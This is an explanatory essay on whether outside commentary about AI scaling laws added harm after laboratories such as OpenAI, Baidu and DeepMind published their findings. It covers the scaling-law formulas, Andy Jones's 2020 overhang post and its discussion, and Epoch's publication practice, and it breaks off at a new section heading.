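# The marginal harm of discussing AI scaling after laboratories have published scaling laws

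## The question and the ideas behind it

The marginal harm of discussing AI scaling is the harm outsiders do by writing about the effects of making AI models larger, beyond any harm the laboratories' own publications have already done. The question arose among people who worry about the risks of advanced AI. From 2018 to 2022, the leading laboratories published evidence that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and use more computation to train them. Some of those worried about the risks argued that essayists and forecasters who discussed these findings told rival companies almost nothing new. Others replied that the rivals had been slow to act on the findings, and that a good explanation could prompt them to act sooner.

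A series of events in 2020 illustrates the question. In January, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), by a team mostly from OpenAI, reported that the errors of language models shrink along smooth curves as the models grow. In May, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. In July, Jones (2020), a machine learning researcher in London, explained what this meant for everyone else in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* Jones defined an overhang as a period in which people could already build transformative AI but have not, because nobody has realised that it is possible. Jones put the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million in computation and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital, so a project a hundred times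 larger than GPT-3, at $1 billion or more, would take about one per cent of that. On 28 July, the technology news site Slashdot brought the argument to a much wider technical audience.

In a long comment on the original post, an independent writer known as Gwern argued that Google's two AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, had the money and machines to build such a model but had not done so because they did not believe in scaling. One reader offered to share the comment on other forums. Another, in the discussion below *Are we in an AI overhang?*, was uneasy about this because OpenAI seemed more altruistic than a typical AI group, and the comment was "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with them". Someone answered that any technology executive would wonder, unprompted, why a competitor had a capability that their own firm lacked. Another reply was that wondering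 might not lead a firm to act. "It takes a lot to turn the ship", and traditional carmakers had barely moved toward electric cars, though they could have thought of switching at any time in the previous fifteen years.

In this story, OpenAI is a frontier laboratory, an organisation that trains the most capable models of its time. Google is a follower, which could train such models but had not yet committed to doing so. The baseline is what Google would have learned from OpenAI's papers and products, rumours and staff moves, and what it would have done, without Jones and Gwern. Marginal harm is the harm the two writers added to that baseline.

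### Scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis

A language model predicts text using adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The dataset that Kaplan and colleagues used had 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens. In training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

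Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and researchers average this over test text. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3. At one in five the loss is about 1.6, and a model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero.

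Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at about six operations per parameter per token, two to run the model on the token and four to work out the adjustments:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists a DeepMind model of 2022, Chinchilla, at 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

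A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from one or more of these quantities, and researchers obtain it by fitting a curve to the results of many training runs. The usual form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, has a floor and a power of the quantity scaled:

L(x) = L∞ + a × x^(−α)

Here x can be parameters, tokens or compute, L∞ is the loss that remains no matter how large x gets, a is a constant, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as x grows. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without L∞. Their α for parameters was about 0.076, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, if the model has enough data. For optimally allocated compute, α was about 0.050, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

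Such a formula summarises experiments and is not guaranteed to hold outside them. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between settings, and Kaplan and colleagues expected their own trend to flatten before it reached zero. The advice developers draw from a law can also change. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They concluded that the large models of the day had been trained on far too little text for their size, and that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion.

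The scaling hypothesis is the much larger claim that scaling up simple methods is enough, or nearly enough, to reach very general AI. Gwern set it out in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. In the strong version, once researchers have a design that scales, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on many varied tasks. Gwern attributed a weak version to DeepMind, in which scale matters but researchers must first invent the right components, similar to the parts of a brain, one by one.

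A loss curve cannot show which version is right, because loss is an average over many small predictions and nobody had a formula for deriving abilities from it. Extending GPT-3's curve by up to a thousandfold in compute gave a loss about 30 per cent lower. Gwern, in an otherwise enthusiastic essay, admitted to not knowing what a model could do at that level and to knowing of nobody who did.

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that larger language models would perform better and learn from fewer examples. Before spending a billion dollars, an executive would need to believe more than what OpenAI had measured. Jones and Gwern wrote about what larger models might be worth and who could afford them.

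### True information as a hazard

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) uses it for the risk that true information, if it spreads, will do harm or help somebody to do harm. The definition concerns true information, and although the scaling laws were measured results, the scaling hypothesis was still a conjecture in 2020. If it had been badly wrong, spreading it would mainly have cost its followers money. Calling the commentary an information hazard therefore assumes that the hypothesis was at least roughly right.

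Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can be risky. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can work out alone. Bostrom's examples include using fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something particularly potent, even if it is already "known". Someone looking for a powerful option has a vast number of possibilities to search through, and drawing attention to a potent one shortens the search. Bostrom therefore thinks that discussing an idea that is already public can do further harm.

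In Bostrom's scheme, Kaplan's exponents are data and the proposition that scale works is an idea. An outsider who explains both after publication can create an attention hazard at most. Bostrom shows that such a hazard is possible, but he is cataloguing harms, and he expressly does not estimate how common or serious they are or weigh them against the benefits of information. He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can advertise its value.

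### Whether faster adoption is a harm

All of this assumes that it is bad for followers to take up scaling sooner. The main reason to think so is that it leaves less time to prepare. Researchers do not yet know how to make very capable systems reliably safe, and governments move even more slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, warns that the pace of development can push companies to put speed before risk management and makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern AI. Evidence about a new system's effects also takes time to gather, and if the next system arrives a year early, there is one year less to gather it.

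The other reason is competition. A laboratory with a comfortable lead can hold a model back for three months of testing and stay ahead. If several rivals are close behind, it may lose the lead by waiting, and each rival is in the same position. Bostrom describes something similar in military research. If secrets leak faster as the gap widens, a leader that races ahead may gain no lasting advantage and only speed both sides towards more destructive weapons. The reader who objected to Gwern's comment had a narrower worry, that the newcomers would care less about safety than OpenAI did. That worry depends on a favourable view of OpenAI, and people who don't share that view have less reason to mind its rivals catching up.

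Many people do not count faster adoption as a harm. Some think catastrophe is unlikely and the benefits to medicine and science are large, so they consider delay harmful. Others take the danger seriously but still see an advantage in moving early. They argue that if companies leave easy improvements unused for years, creating an overhang, someone will eventually adopt them all at once, and AI capabilities will jump instead of rising gradually.

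Suppose early spending speeds progress up by a month now but slows it by half a month later, because the easy gains have been used up. Safety researchers then have half a month less in total. This is still a good trade if a month of safety research with powerful systems available is worth more than two months of research before they exist. The argument fails if early spending also leads to more chip factories and power stations, because the later slowdown may then never come. In 2020, Jones thought that a hundredfold expansion by several companies at once could use up the supply of suitable chips, and that manufacturers could respond by making more but were unlikely to do so within months.

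### The two claims

On the first view, commentary adds little because the only readers who could do damage with it already have the information. Training a frontier model takes money and specialists that few organisations have, and the specialists read one another's papers. Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. A commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* pointed out that in 2019 Google Brain took half a year to build a transformer eight times larger than GPT-2, and concluded that size was a key ingredient. Once OpenAI let outside developers use GPT-3, its rivals could also see for themselves what they lacked. In its survey of writing on information hazards, Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, uses the term "counterfactual rarity" to mean how few other people have a piece of information or will soon get it anyway.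 On this view, the counterfactual rarity of information about scaling was close to nil. The LessWrong moderator who promoted Jones's post reasoned similarly, judging that the outlook was already fairly common among machine learning researchers, while a clear write-up could help people who cared about safety to coordinate.

The second claim starts from the difference between knowing a result and committing a budget to it. Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that OpenAI's competitors could have copied its approach with some effort but lacked "the courage of their convictions". The essay quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that neural networks had needed data, computation and then the conviction that the mixture would work. It also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought that the one atomic secret worth keeping was that a bomb could be built at all, since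 a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to it. If competitors mainly lacked conviction, a writer could speed them up without supplying any new facts. One way is synthesis, which combines scattered public findings until a conclusion becomes visible or usable, as Jones did with training costs and corporate budgets. Another is legitimation, which makes the claim respectable enough for people who control money to act on it. An engineer at Google who wanted a bigger training run could forward Jones's arithmetic to a manager who would not read Kaplan's paper. If a follower has billions to spend, bringing its decision forward by even a few months could matter.

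These claims conflict less than they seem to. Google's researchers may have learned nothing from the essays while someone above them found in the essays a reason to say yes. The two sides disagree about what was holding the followers back, and the early record counts against both. Jones had expected GPT-3 to set off projects a hundred times larger within months. Nine months later no company had announced one, and Jones wrote that persuading the people with the budgets was evidently much harder than expected. The delay counts against the idea that executives would see the point at once, and equally against the power of essays, since Jones's and Gwern's had been in circulation the whole time. About two years after the post, a further comment in the same discussion described DeepMind and Google Brain as having moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020, but by then they had also had two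 years to look at GPT-3.

The question is now historical for these findings about initial training. By late 2026 every large developer acts on them, so an essay on Kaplan's curves can no longer lead any of them to do so sooner. *Agentic Large Language Models* teaches students the rule of thumb from the Chinchilla work, about 20 training tokens per parameter.

The question is still open for newer findings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from further training after the initial run and from extra computation during use, when a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Laboratories now publish much less about how they get such results. An outsider who works out a method from products and hints may therefore tell followers something they could not have read in a paper.

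## What the laboratories published, and what a reader could do with it

Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind published their earlier findings on scale in one blog post and five papers between December 2017 and March 2022. A reader could learn from them how fast the leading laboratories' use of computation was growing, how much additional computation lowered a model's loss, and how to split a budget between a larger model and more training text. OpenAI's advice on the split was wrong, and several other developers followed it until DeepMind corrected it in 2022.

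### Baidu's learning curves

The earliest of the papers came from Baidu, the Chinese search company. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error falls as training data grows. They took leading designs for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and trained them on random slices of a dataset, each about twice as large as the one before. For each slice they searched for the model size that did best. The work took roughly 50 years of time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most developers use for training. In all four areas the error followed the same kind of curve:

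ε(m) = α × m^β

Here ε is the error on examples the model has not seen, m is the number of training examples, α is a constant for the task, and β is a negative number that sets how steeply the error falls. For image classification β was about −0.31, so halving the error takes about nine times as much data. For language models that predict whole words β was about −0.07, so it takes nearly 40,000 times as much.

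A better design lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues therefore recommended more data and computation as a lower-risk complement to the search for new designs, which they said often depends on "unreliable epiphany". They also proposed using the curves to work out how much computation a target accuracy would need, before a company decides how many machines to buy.

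Baidu had a usable scaling law two years before OpenAI published one, but OpenAI built GPT-3. This fits the view that followers lacked conviction more than facts, but only loosely, because Baidu's curves were about data, its language models used an older design than the transformer, and the slope for language looked discouraging.

### What the field was spending

Researchers also carried this knowledge between laboratories. Dario Amodei was the first author of Deep Speech 2, one of the speech systems in Baidu's tests, and had joined OpenAI by the time it began publishing its own work on scale. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018), by Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total rise of more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for chips, would have given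 a sevenfold rise.

The next day, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, repeated the finding in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), with the original figure of 3.5 months. The group added that it had not verified the calculations. It is hard to see what harm this could have added to that of OpenAI's own announcement.

The chart in the post, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, starts with AlexNet, an image recogniser from 2012, and ends with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind announced in 2017. Its unit is the petaflop/s-day, or 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, which comes to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards for five to six days. Amodei and Hernandez assumed that the cards ran at a third of their top speed and got about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. They hoped such estimates were right to within a factor of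 two or three. They estimated that the hardware behind the largest runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars. The world was spending $1 trillion a year on hardware, so budgets could still grow a great deal.

All of this concerned spending, and a reader could not tell from it how much performance would improve with ten times the spending. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that people took the trend as a sign that extremely capable systems would come sooner, when the same data could easily support the opposite reading. If progress since 2012 had needed 300,000 times as much compute, it was very expensive and might slow once budgets stopped growing. Choosing between these readings required knowing how performance depends on compute.

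### What the spending bought

Kaplan and colleagues supplied that in January 2020. Their three basic laws for language models, with the constants filled in, are:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

L, N and D are loss, parameters and training tokens as before, except that N leaves out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and word positions. C is compute in petaflop/s-days. Each law applies when the other two quantities are not limiting the model's performance. The large constants depend on how the developer splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning, so a follower that splits text differently would have to refit them.

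Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of a network hardly affected its loss. When they held the number of parameters fixed and varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few per cent. Anyone who read this and later built a similar model could have skipped much of the search for a good shape.

They also worked out how to spend a budget. The best model size for a given amount of compute was:

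N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × C^0.73

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." It recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.4 times larger, give it only 1.9 times as much text, and stop training well before the model has finished improving.

GPT-3 was partly a test of this. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models that OpenAI trained, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested on tasks with either no worked examples or a few in the prompt. Results on most tasks improved fairly smoothly with size, and larger models gained more from the examples. On the quiz questions in TriviaQA, the largest model got 64.3 per cent right with no examples and 71.2 per cent with several. The second score was higher than those of models that other researchers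 had trained specially for the task and tested under the same conditions. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, October 2020) extended the laws to images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems. In every case, the same type of network improved along the same type of curve, this time with a floor that the loss approaches. The best model size always grew as roughly the 0.7 power of compute, which surprised the team. They concluded that the scaling laws found in language were general and that larger compute budgets should go mostly into larger models.

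DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* found that the best model size grows more slowly with compute than OpenAI had estimated. Hoffmann and colleagues measured this growth in three ways. In one, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Models that were too small lacked capacity, while those that were too large used up the budget before training on enough text. The best size grew as the 0.49 power of compute, where OpenAI had found 0.73. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46.

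Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. Developers lower it during a run, and the final loss is lowest when the learning rate stops falling at about the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, after tests on a network of 3 million parameters suggested that the choice mattered little. When they measured the loss partway through a run, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than it would have been in a run planned to end at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues think this helped lead the earlier study to favour larger models over more text. Most of OpenAI's models were also much smaller than DeepMind's, and the trend curves slightly as models grow.

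Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the estimated minimum loss, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss came from too little text. For Chinchilla, which used about the same compute but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, the formula gives 1.94.

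### A follower with 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a follower had 10²⁴ FLOP to use for training. A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than 300 years, and a thousand of them would need about four months. Real followers were working at this scale. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, which comes to about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

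Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N, so:

10²⁴ = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

This gives about 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens.

OpenAI's rule measures compute in petaflop/s-days, so the budget of 10²⁴ operations is first divided by 8.64 × 10¹⁹, which gives about 11,570. Raising that to the power 0.73 and multiplying by 1.3 billion gives 1.2 trillion parameters, which leaves enough compute for only 139 billion tokens.

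In OpenAI's rule, C is the least compute that could reach a given loss, using very small batches of text at each step. A run with batches of a practical size uses about twice as much, so arguably only half the budget should go into the formula. That gives about 725 billion parameters and 230 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues seem to have read the rule this way, because the model size they attribute to OpenAI's method at 10²¹ FLOP matches what the formula gives for half that budget.

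The table shows these answers beside the result of minimising DeepMind's printed formula directly. All the losses in the last column come from that formula.

| Method | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule of thumb | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 20 | 1.92 |
| Chinchilla formula, rounded constants | 41 billion | 4.0 trillion | 98 | 1.91 |
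| Kaplan and colleagues, half the budget counted | 725 billion | 230 billion | 0.3 | 2.00 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, whole budget counted | 1.2 trillion | 139 billion | 0.1 | 2.03 |

The two Chinchilla answers differ by more than a factor of two in model size, but their predicted losses are almost the same. A follower did not need the exact optimum, so it mattered little in practice that *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a paper by outside researchers, later questioned DeepMind's fit. Following OpenAI's advice wasted far more compute. If DeepMind's formula holds at this scale, a run with 20 tokens per parameter could reach a loss of 2.00 with between a seventh and an eighth of the compute that OpenAI's advice required. To anyone still training the old way, DeepMind's freely published paper was therefore as useful as a severalfold increase in hardware.

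A careful reader might have been suspicious earlier, because Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their own laws contradict each other when extended far enough. Their plan for allocating compute adds training text so slowly that the law for data eventually allows less improvement than the law for compute predicts. They estimated that this happens at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, to within a factor of ten, and expected their laws to fail there or sooner. The follower's figure of 11,570 petaflop/s-days is close to that estimate.

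Few developers seem to have heeded the warning. Gopher, GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, a model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, although they ranged from 175 to 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues linked this pattern to OpenAI's advice and the example of GPT-3. The pattern is some of the best evidence that laboratories elsewhere read the original papers closely enough to copy an error in them, without needing an essayist's help. It is weaker evidence that the papers led companies to build large models at all, since a company might consult them only after deciding to build one.

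A follower could also have checked the claims before committing to a large run. The largest of DeepMind's nine fixed budgets was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.3 per cent of this follower's compute. OpenAI later relied on the same approach for a much larger run. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a scaling law to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and, shortly after GPT-4's training began, accurately predicted its final loss.

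Developers have since moved away from both prescriptions and often train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They do so because the 20-token rule, as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, minimises loss for a fixed training budget and does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards.

### Why they published

The researchers mostly gave ordinary scientific and practical reasons for their work. Hestness and colleagues wanted to help developers find faults in their training and help chip designers plan. Kaplan and colleagues hoped someone would find a theory that explained the curves, and compared their laws to the gas laws, which describe a gas without following its molecules. Brown and colleagues hoped to "stimulate study of few-shot learning". Hoffmann and colleagues argued that a developer can usually train a very large model only once, and so must choose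 a good size before training. They described their methods as "easy to reproduce".

OpenAI's 2018 post is the exception. Writing for OpenAI, Amodei and Hernandez argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start addressing safety and malicious use, and that policymakers needed foresight. People outside the laboratories later defended their own writing about scaling on much the same grounds. The post also invited readers to apply for jobs at OpenAI.

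In their closing discussions, neither Kaplan and colleagues nor Henighan and colleagues considered whether rivals might act on the curves. Both teams did thank Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who are known for their writing on AI risk, for discussions and feedback. The acknowledgements do not record whether anyone advised against publication.

### What the papers left out

A reader who accepted every result still could not train the models from the papers alone. OpenAI and DeepMind did not release the training code for these models. Baidu's work was easier to repeat, at least in part, because the team had used public translation software and several public datasets.

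Data was a larger gap, because the example needs 1.8 trillion tokens, about 80 times as many as Kaplan and colleagues had in their whole dataset. They did explain that they built it from web pages linked on Reddit, using only links that had received at least three points from other users. Hoffmann and colleagues listed the sources of their own training text, including 45 per cent from a web crawl and 30 per cent from books, but DeepMind did not release most of the collection. They warned that future models would need far more text than developers were then using, and that more text would help only if its quality was high.

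A reader also had to solve engineering problems. Large models can become unstable in training if the learning rate is too high. Kaplan and colleagues published a formula for choosing the rate, but they said it breaks down above 10 billion parameters, and it reaches zero at around 12 billion. Brown and colleagues filled some of the gap with a table of layers, widths, batch sizes and learning rates for models up to 175 billion parameters. A company could not learn from a table how to keep a thousand chips working together for four months. Baidu's researchers had run out of memory on their largest models, and their longest runs had taken six weeks. In *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a write-up of a discussion among researchers, one participant compared training such models to running experiments at large particle accelerators.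 Different teams have to run the experiments, maintain the machines, develop the algorithms and look for problems in the result.

The papers also did not settle how loss relates to useful abilities. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would mean better performance on real language tasks, and warned that smooth curves might hide sudden changes in what models can do. Later papers gave encouraging examples. Henighan and colleagues retrained image-generating models to classify photographs, and found that larger models kept making fewer classification errors even as the image-generation loss approached its floor. The GPT-3 paper added dozens of examples in language.

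Still, nobody could have predicted Chinchilla's abilities from its loss. By DeepMind's formula, its loss was only about 3 per cent lower than Gopher's, but it scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters had expected the best score to reach 63.4 per cent by June 2023, more than a year after the paper appeared. Yet Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. A company that wanted a model for a particular job would have had to build it, or wait for someone else to, before knowing how well it worked.

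Finally, the papers made no commercial case for scaling. Hestness and colleagues mentioned better products in general terms, and Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that a smaller model is cheaper to run. Neither team estimated what customers might pay or how a large training run would compare with a company's other investments. Commentators without a laboratory could do little to supply the missing code, private data or engineering experience, but they could argue about the commercial value of a lower loss.

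## The argument that commentary adds little

However persuasive an essay on scaling is, it does harm only if some follower acts differently because of it. People who think this hardly ever happens argue roughly as follows:

1. The finding is already public.
2. The organisations able to act on it employ researchers who read the laboratories' own papers.
3. These organisations already have strong incentives to act on it.
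4. So commentary hardly changes what they do or when they do it.

The first premise is true of the scaling laws that Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind published, and the second is mostly true. Developers at several companies seem to have followed OpenAI's mistaken advice about training text, so they had presumably read it. Still, people can miss things in a public paper. GPT-3 had already used more than a third of the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail. In the discussion below *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones found it strange that almost nobody had noticed this. Google's specialists may have read the paper more closely than the forum's readers did.

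The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which concerns incentives. Incentives depend on beliefs, so the same facts can give one person an overwhelming incentive to invest and another almost none. One reader of Jones's post asked whether there was more than a 30 per cent chance that Google was right to hold back. Jones accepted the figure, but thought a company would have to be mad not to spend a billion dollars on the other 70 per cent chance of being first to market with a trillion-dollar technology. On those figures the bet returns $700 billion on average, and it would still break even if the chance of success were one in a thousand. Another reader doubted that GPT-3 had a large enough market to be worth Google's time, and pointed out that somebody with the authority to approve spending $15 million would have to think otherwise.

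The conclusion also requires companies to act promptly on the incentives they have. The exchange below Jones's post was largely about whether they do.

### The exchange of July 2020

In a reply collected in *All of Andy Jones's Comments + Replies*, Jones answered the warning about Gwern's comment by saying that even without the comment, executives would ask why a competitor had something they lacked. Jones expected that the leaders of Google Brain and DeepMind were already fighting over their long-term view of AI.

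Jones was more puzzled that OpenAI had let outside developers use GPT-3, because this gave its rivals such compelling evidence. Perhaps OpenAI had not expected such a strong reaction, or wanted to show investors how it would make money. Jones thought executives now found the question easy to ask largely because they had seen the product. On Jones's account, OpenAI had done most of the persuading before Gwern commented.

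The reader who brought up carmakers and electric cars accepted that the question was easy to ask, but thought this was weak evidence about what a large organisation would do. Someone else agreed and added that no one had seriously doubted that petrol cars would eventually be replaced. The change had always seemed so far off that a small research programme seemed enough, because there was no "fire alarm", an event that makes it clear to everyone that it is time to act.

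The comparison is a fair reply to Jones, but it gives little support to the original warning. Carmakers that had ignored an obvious idea for fifteen years would probably have ignored an essay about it too. An essay is more likely to matter at a company that is already close to acting, where a project's supporters need one more argument.

The moderator who promoted *Are we in an AI overhang?* had worried that spreading the idea of an overhang might be hazardous, but decided after talking to several people that the post added little risk. When Jones asked what had changed the moderator's mind, the moderator expressed hope that a clear write-up would help people coordinate. The moderator also argued that if this post did not circulate, another would take its place and probably say less about safety. Promotion would also mainly send the post to readers who cared about safety, while everyone else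 could already find it on Hacker News and other sites. The post drew 85 comments on Slashdot.

These are reasonable grounds for a decision about promotion, but each person compared their own step with a world in which all the earlier steps had already happened. The argument was that Jones's post added little because OpenAI had already published, and that promoting the post added little because it had already spread. Nobody asked how much the steps after OpenAI's paper added in total.

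Nine months later, nobody had announced a project a hundred times larger than GPT-3, and Jones described the post as "shrill". Jones had written it assuming that other people were about as shaken by GPT-3, but knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety after its release, even in circles where people seemed ready to do so. Jones still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months and believed that companies could afford far bigger projects, but was "not unhappy" that the people with the budgets had been so hard to convince.

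### The Epoch statement of 2022

The same question came up two years later about Epoch, an organisation that studies scaling. *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a group that would collect data on trends in machine learning and forecast when AI might transform society. Its members had already published a dataset of the training compute of more than 100 models, and *The Economist* had reported on it.

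Two days after the announcement, a forum user called ofer asked how the group decided what to analyse and how to present it. Ofer wrote that forecasts could be extremely useful, but getting more people excited about larger models could do harm, and the article in *The Economist* had appeared under the title "The blessings of scale". Jaime Sevilla, one of the founders, replied the same day that talk of scaling was "unlikely to goad major companies to invest much more in AI", because the incentives were already huge. Sevilla wished more people in AI would think about how publications can do harm, but thought that people worried about AI safety had become too cautious and would benefit from seeing the best guesses of those who spent the most time on the subject.

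Sevilla gave no evidence about any particular company and had an obvious interest in the answer. Still, the claim was easier to defend in June 2022 than it would have been in July 2020, because DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia had since trained models larger than GPT-3. The claim concerns only how much major companies invest, so it could hold even if a company spent the same amount a year earlier. It also leaves out smaller developers, which might have weaker incentives and fewer specialists to read the papers.

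Epoch's own practice was more cautious than the statement might suggest. Any staff member could object to a planned publication. If the staff agreed that the harm outweighed the benefit, they would not publish, and if they could not agree, they would ask trusted partners for advice. They shared some unpublished work privately, case by case.

Another user asked how often this had made a difference. Sevilla recalled three long discussions about particular pieces of work, none of which led to a substantive change. He also recalled at least three occasions when the group dropped a project or cut information from an article, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic. This is consistent with the statement if discussing scaling in general adds almost nothing but discussing a few specific topics could add more. Outsiders cannot easily check how Epoch told the two apart. Sevilla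 at first downvoted the follow-up questions, partly because an organisation with secret projects might have to lie when asked about them, but later withdrew the votes.

### Putting numbers on it

Jones, Sevilla and their critics were all making guesses about three quantities, and a simple formula keeps these apart:

H = Σ pᵢ × tᵢ × hᵢ

The expected marginal harm of a piece of commentary, H, is the sum of pᵢtᵢhᵢ over all follower companies. For company i, pᵢ is the probability that the commentary changes its decision, tᵢ is how many months sooner it then acts, and hᵢ is the harm from each of those months. If the company would have made the same decision at the same time after reading Kaplan's paper or trying GPT-3, that case does not count towards pᵢ.

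The number of months can be negative. Jones's post also listed obstacles, including the possibility that competition would wipe out the profits from very large models, and these could have given a reader a reason to wait. If one company's decision would push its rivals to act as well, hᵢ should include the harm from their actions.

The table applies the formula to three imaginary companies, using only made-up inputs. One unit of harm is the harm done when the start-up acts a month sooner.

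| Imaginary follower | Chance that one essay changes its decision | Months gained | Harm per month | Expected harm, one essay | Expected harm, 100 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search company | 0.5% | 6 | 10 | 0.30 | 23.7 |
| Social media company | 1% | 4 | 5 | 0.20 | 12.7 |
| Start-up | 2% | 3 | 1 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Total | | | | 0.56 | about 39 |

For the search company, one essay gives 0.005 × 6 × 10, or 0.30. The total of 0.56 is equivalent to making the search company certain to act a little under two days sooner. Someone who wrote such an essay could fairly say it added very little.

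The last column is calculated on the assumption that each essay has an independent chance of succeeding and that a company needs persuading only once. The chance that at least one of a hundred essays persuades the search company is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, about 39 per cent. Together, the hundred essays do about 70 times the expected harm of one, which is equivalent to making the search company act nearly four months sooner.

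These results depend heavily on that assumption of independence. If all hundred essays make the same argument to the same few executives, and each executive either accepts it on first reading or never does, the total stays at 0.56. If the executives had already made up their minds after reading OpenAI's paper, every entry in the last two columns is zero.

The formula also shows why it is hard to draw a conclusion from the followers' slowness. Jones's finding that budget holders are hard to convince suggests a low p. But a company that is hard to convince might otherwise wait for years, so t is large when an essay does succeed. Suppose the search company would have waited another 24 months, and the essay has only a 0.1 per cent chance of moving it. The expected harm is 0.001 × 24 × 10, or 0.24, not much less than the 0.30 in the table. If the company would have acted within a month anyway,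 even an essay with the original 0.5 per cent chance has an expected harm of at most 0.05.

The defences "they would have thought of it anyway" and "nothing would have persuaded them" describe very different companies. The first makes t small and the second makes p small. To establish serious harm, a critic must show that a company was slow to act by itself but open to outside persuasion.

### Many small contributions

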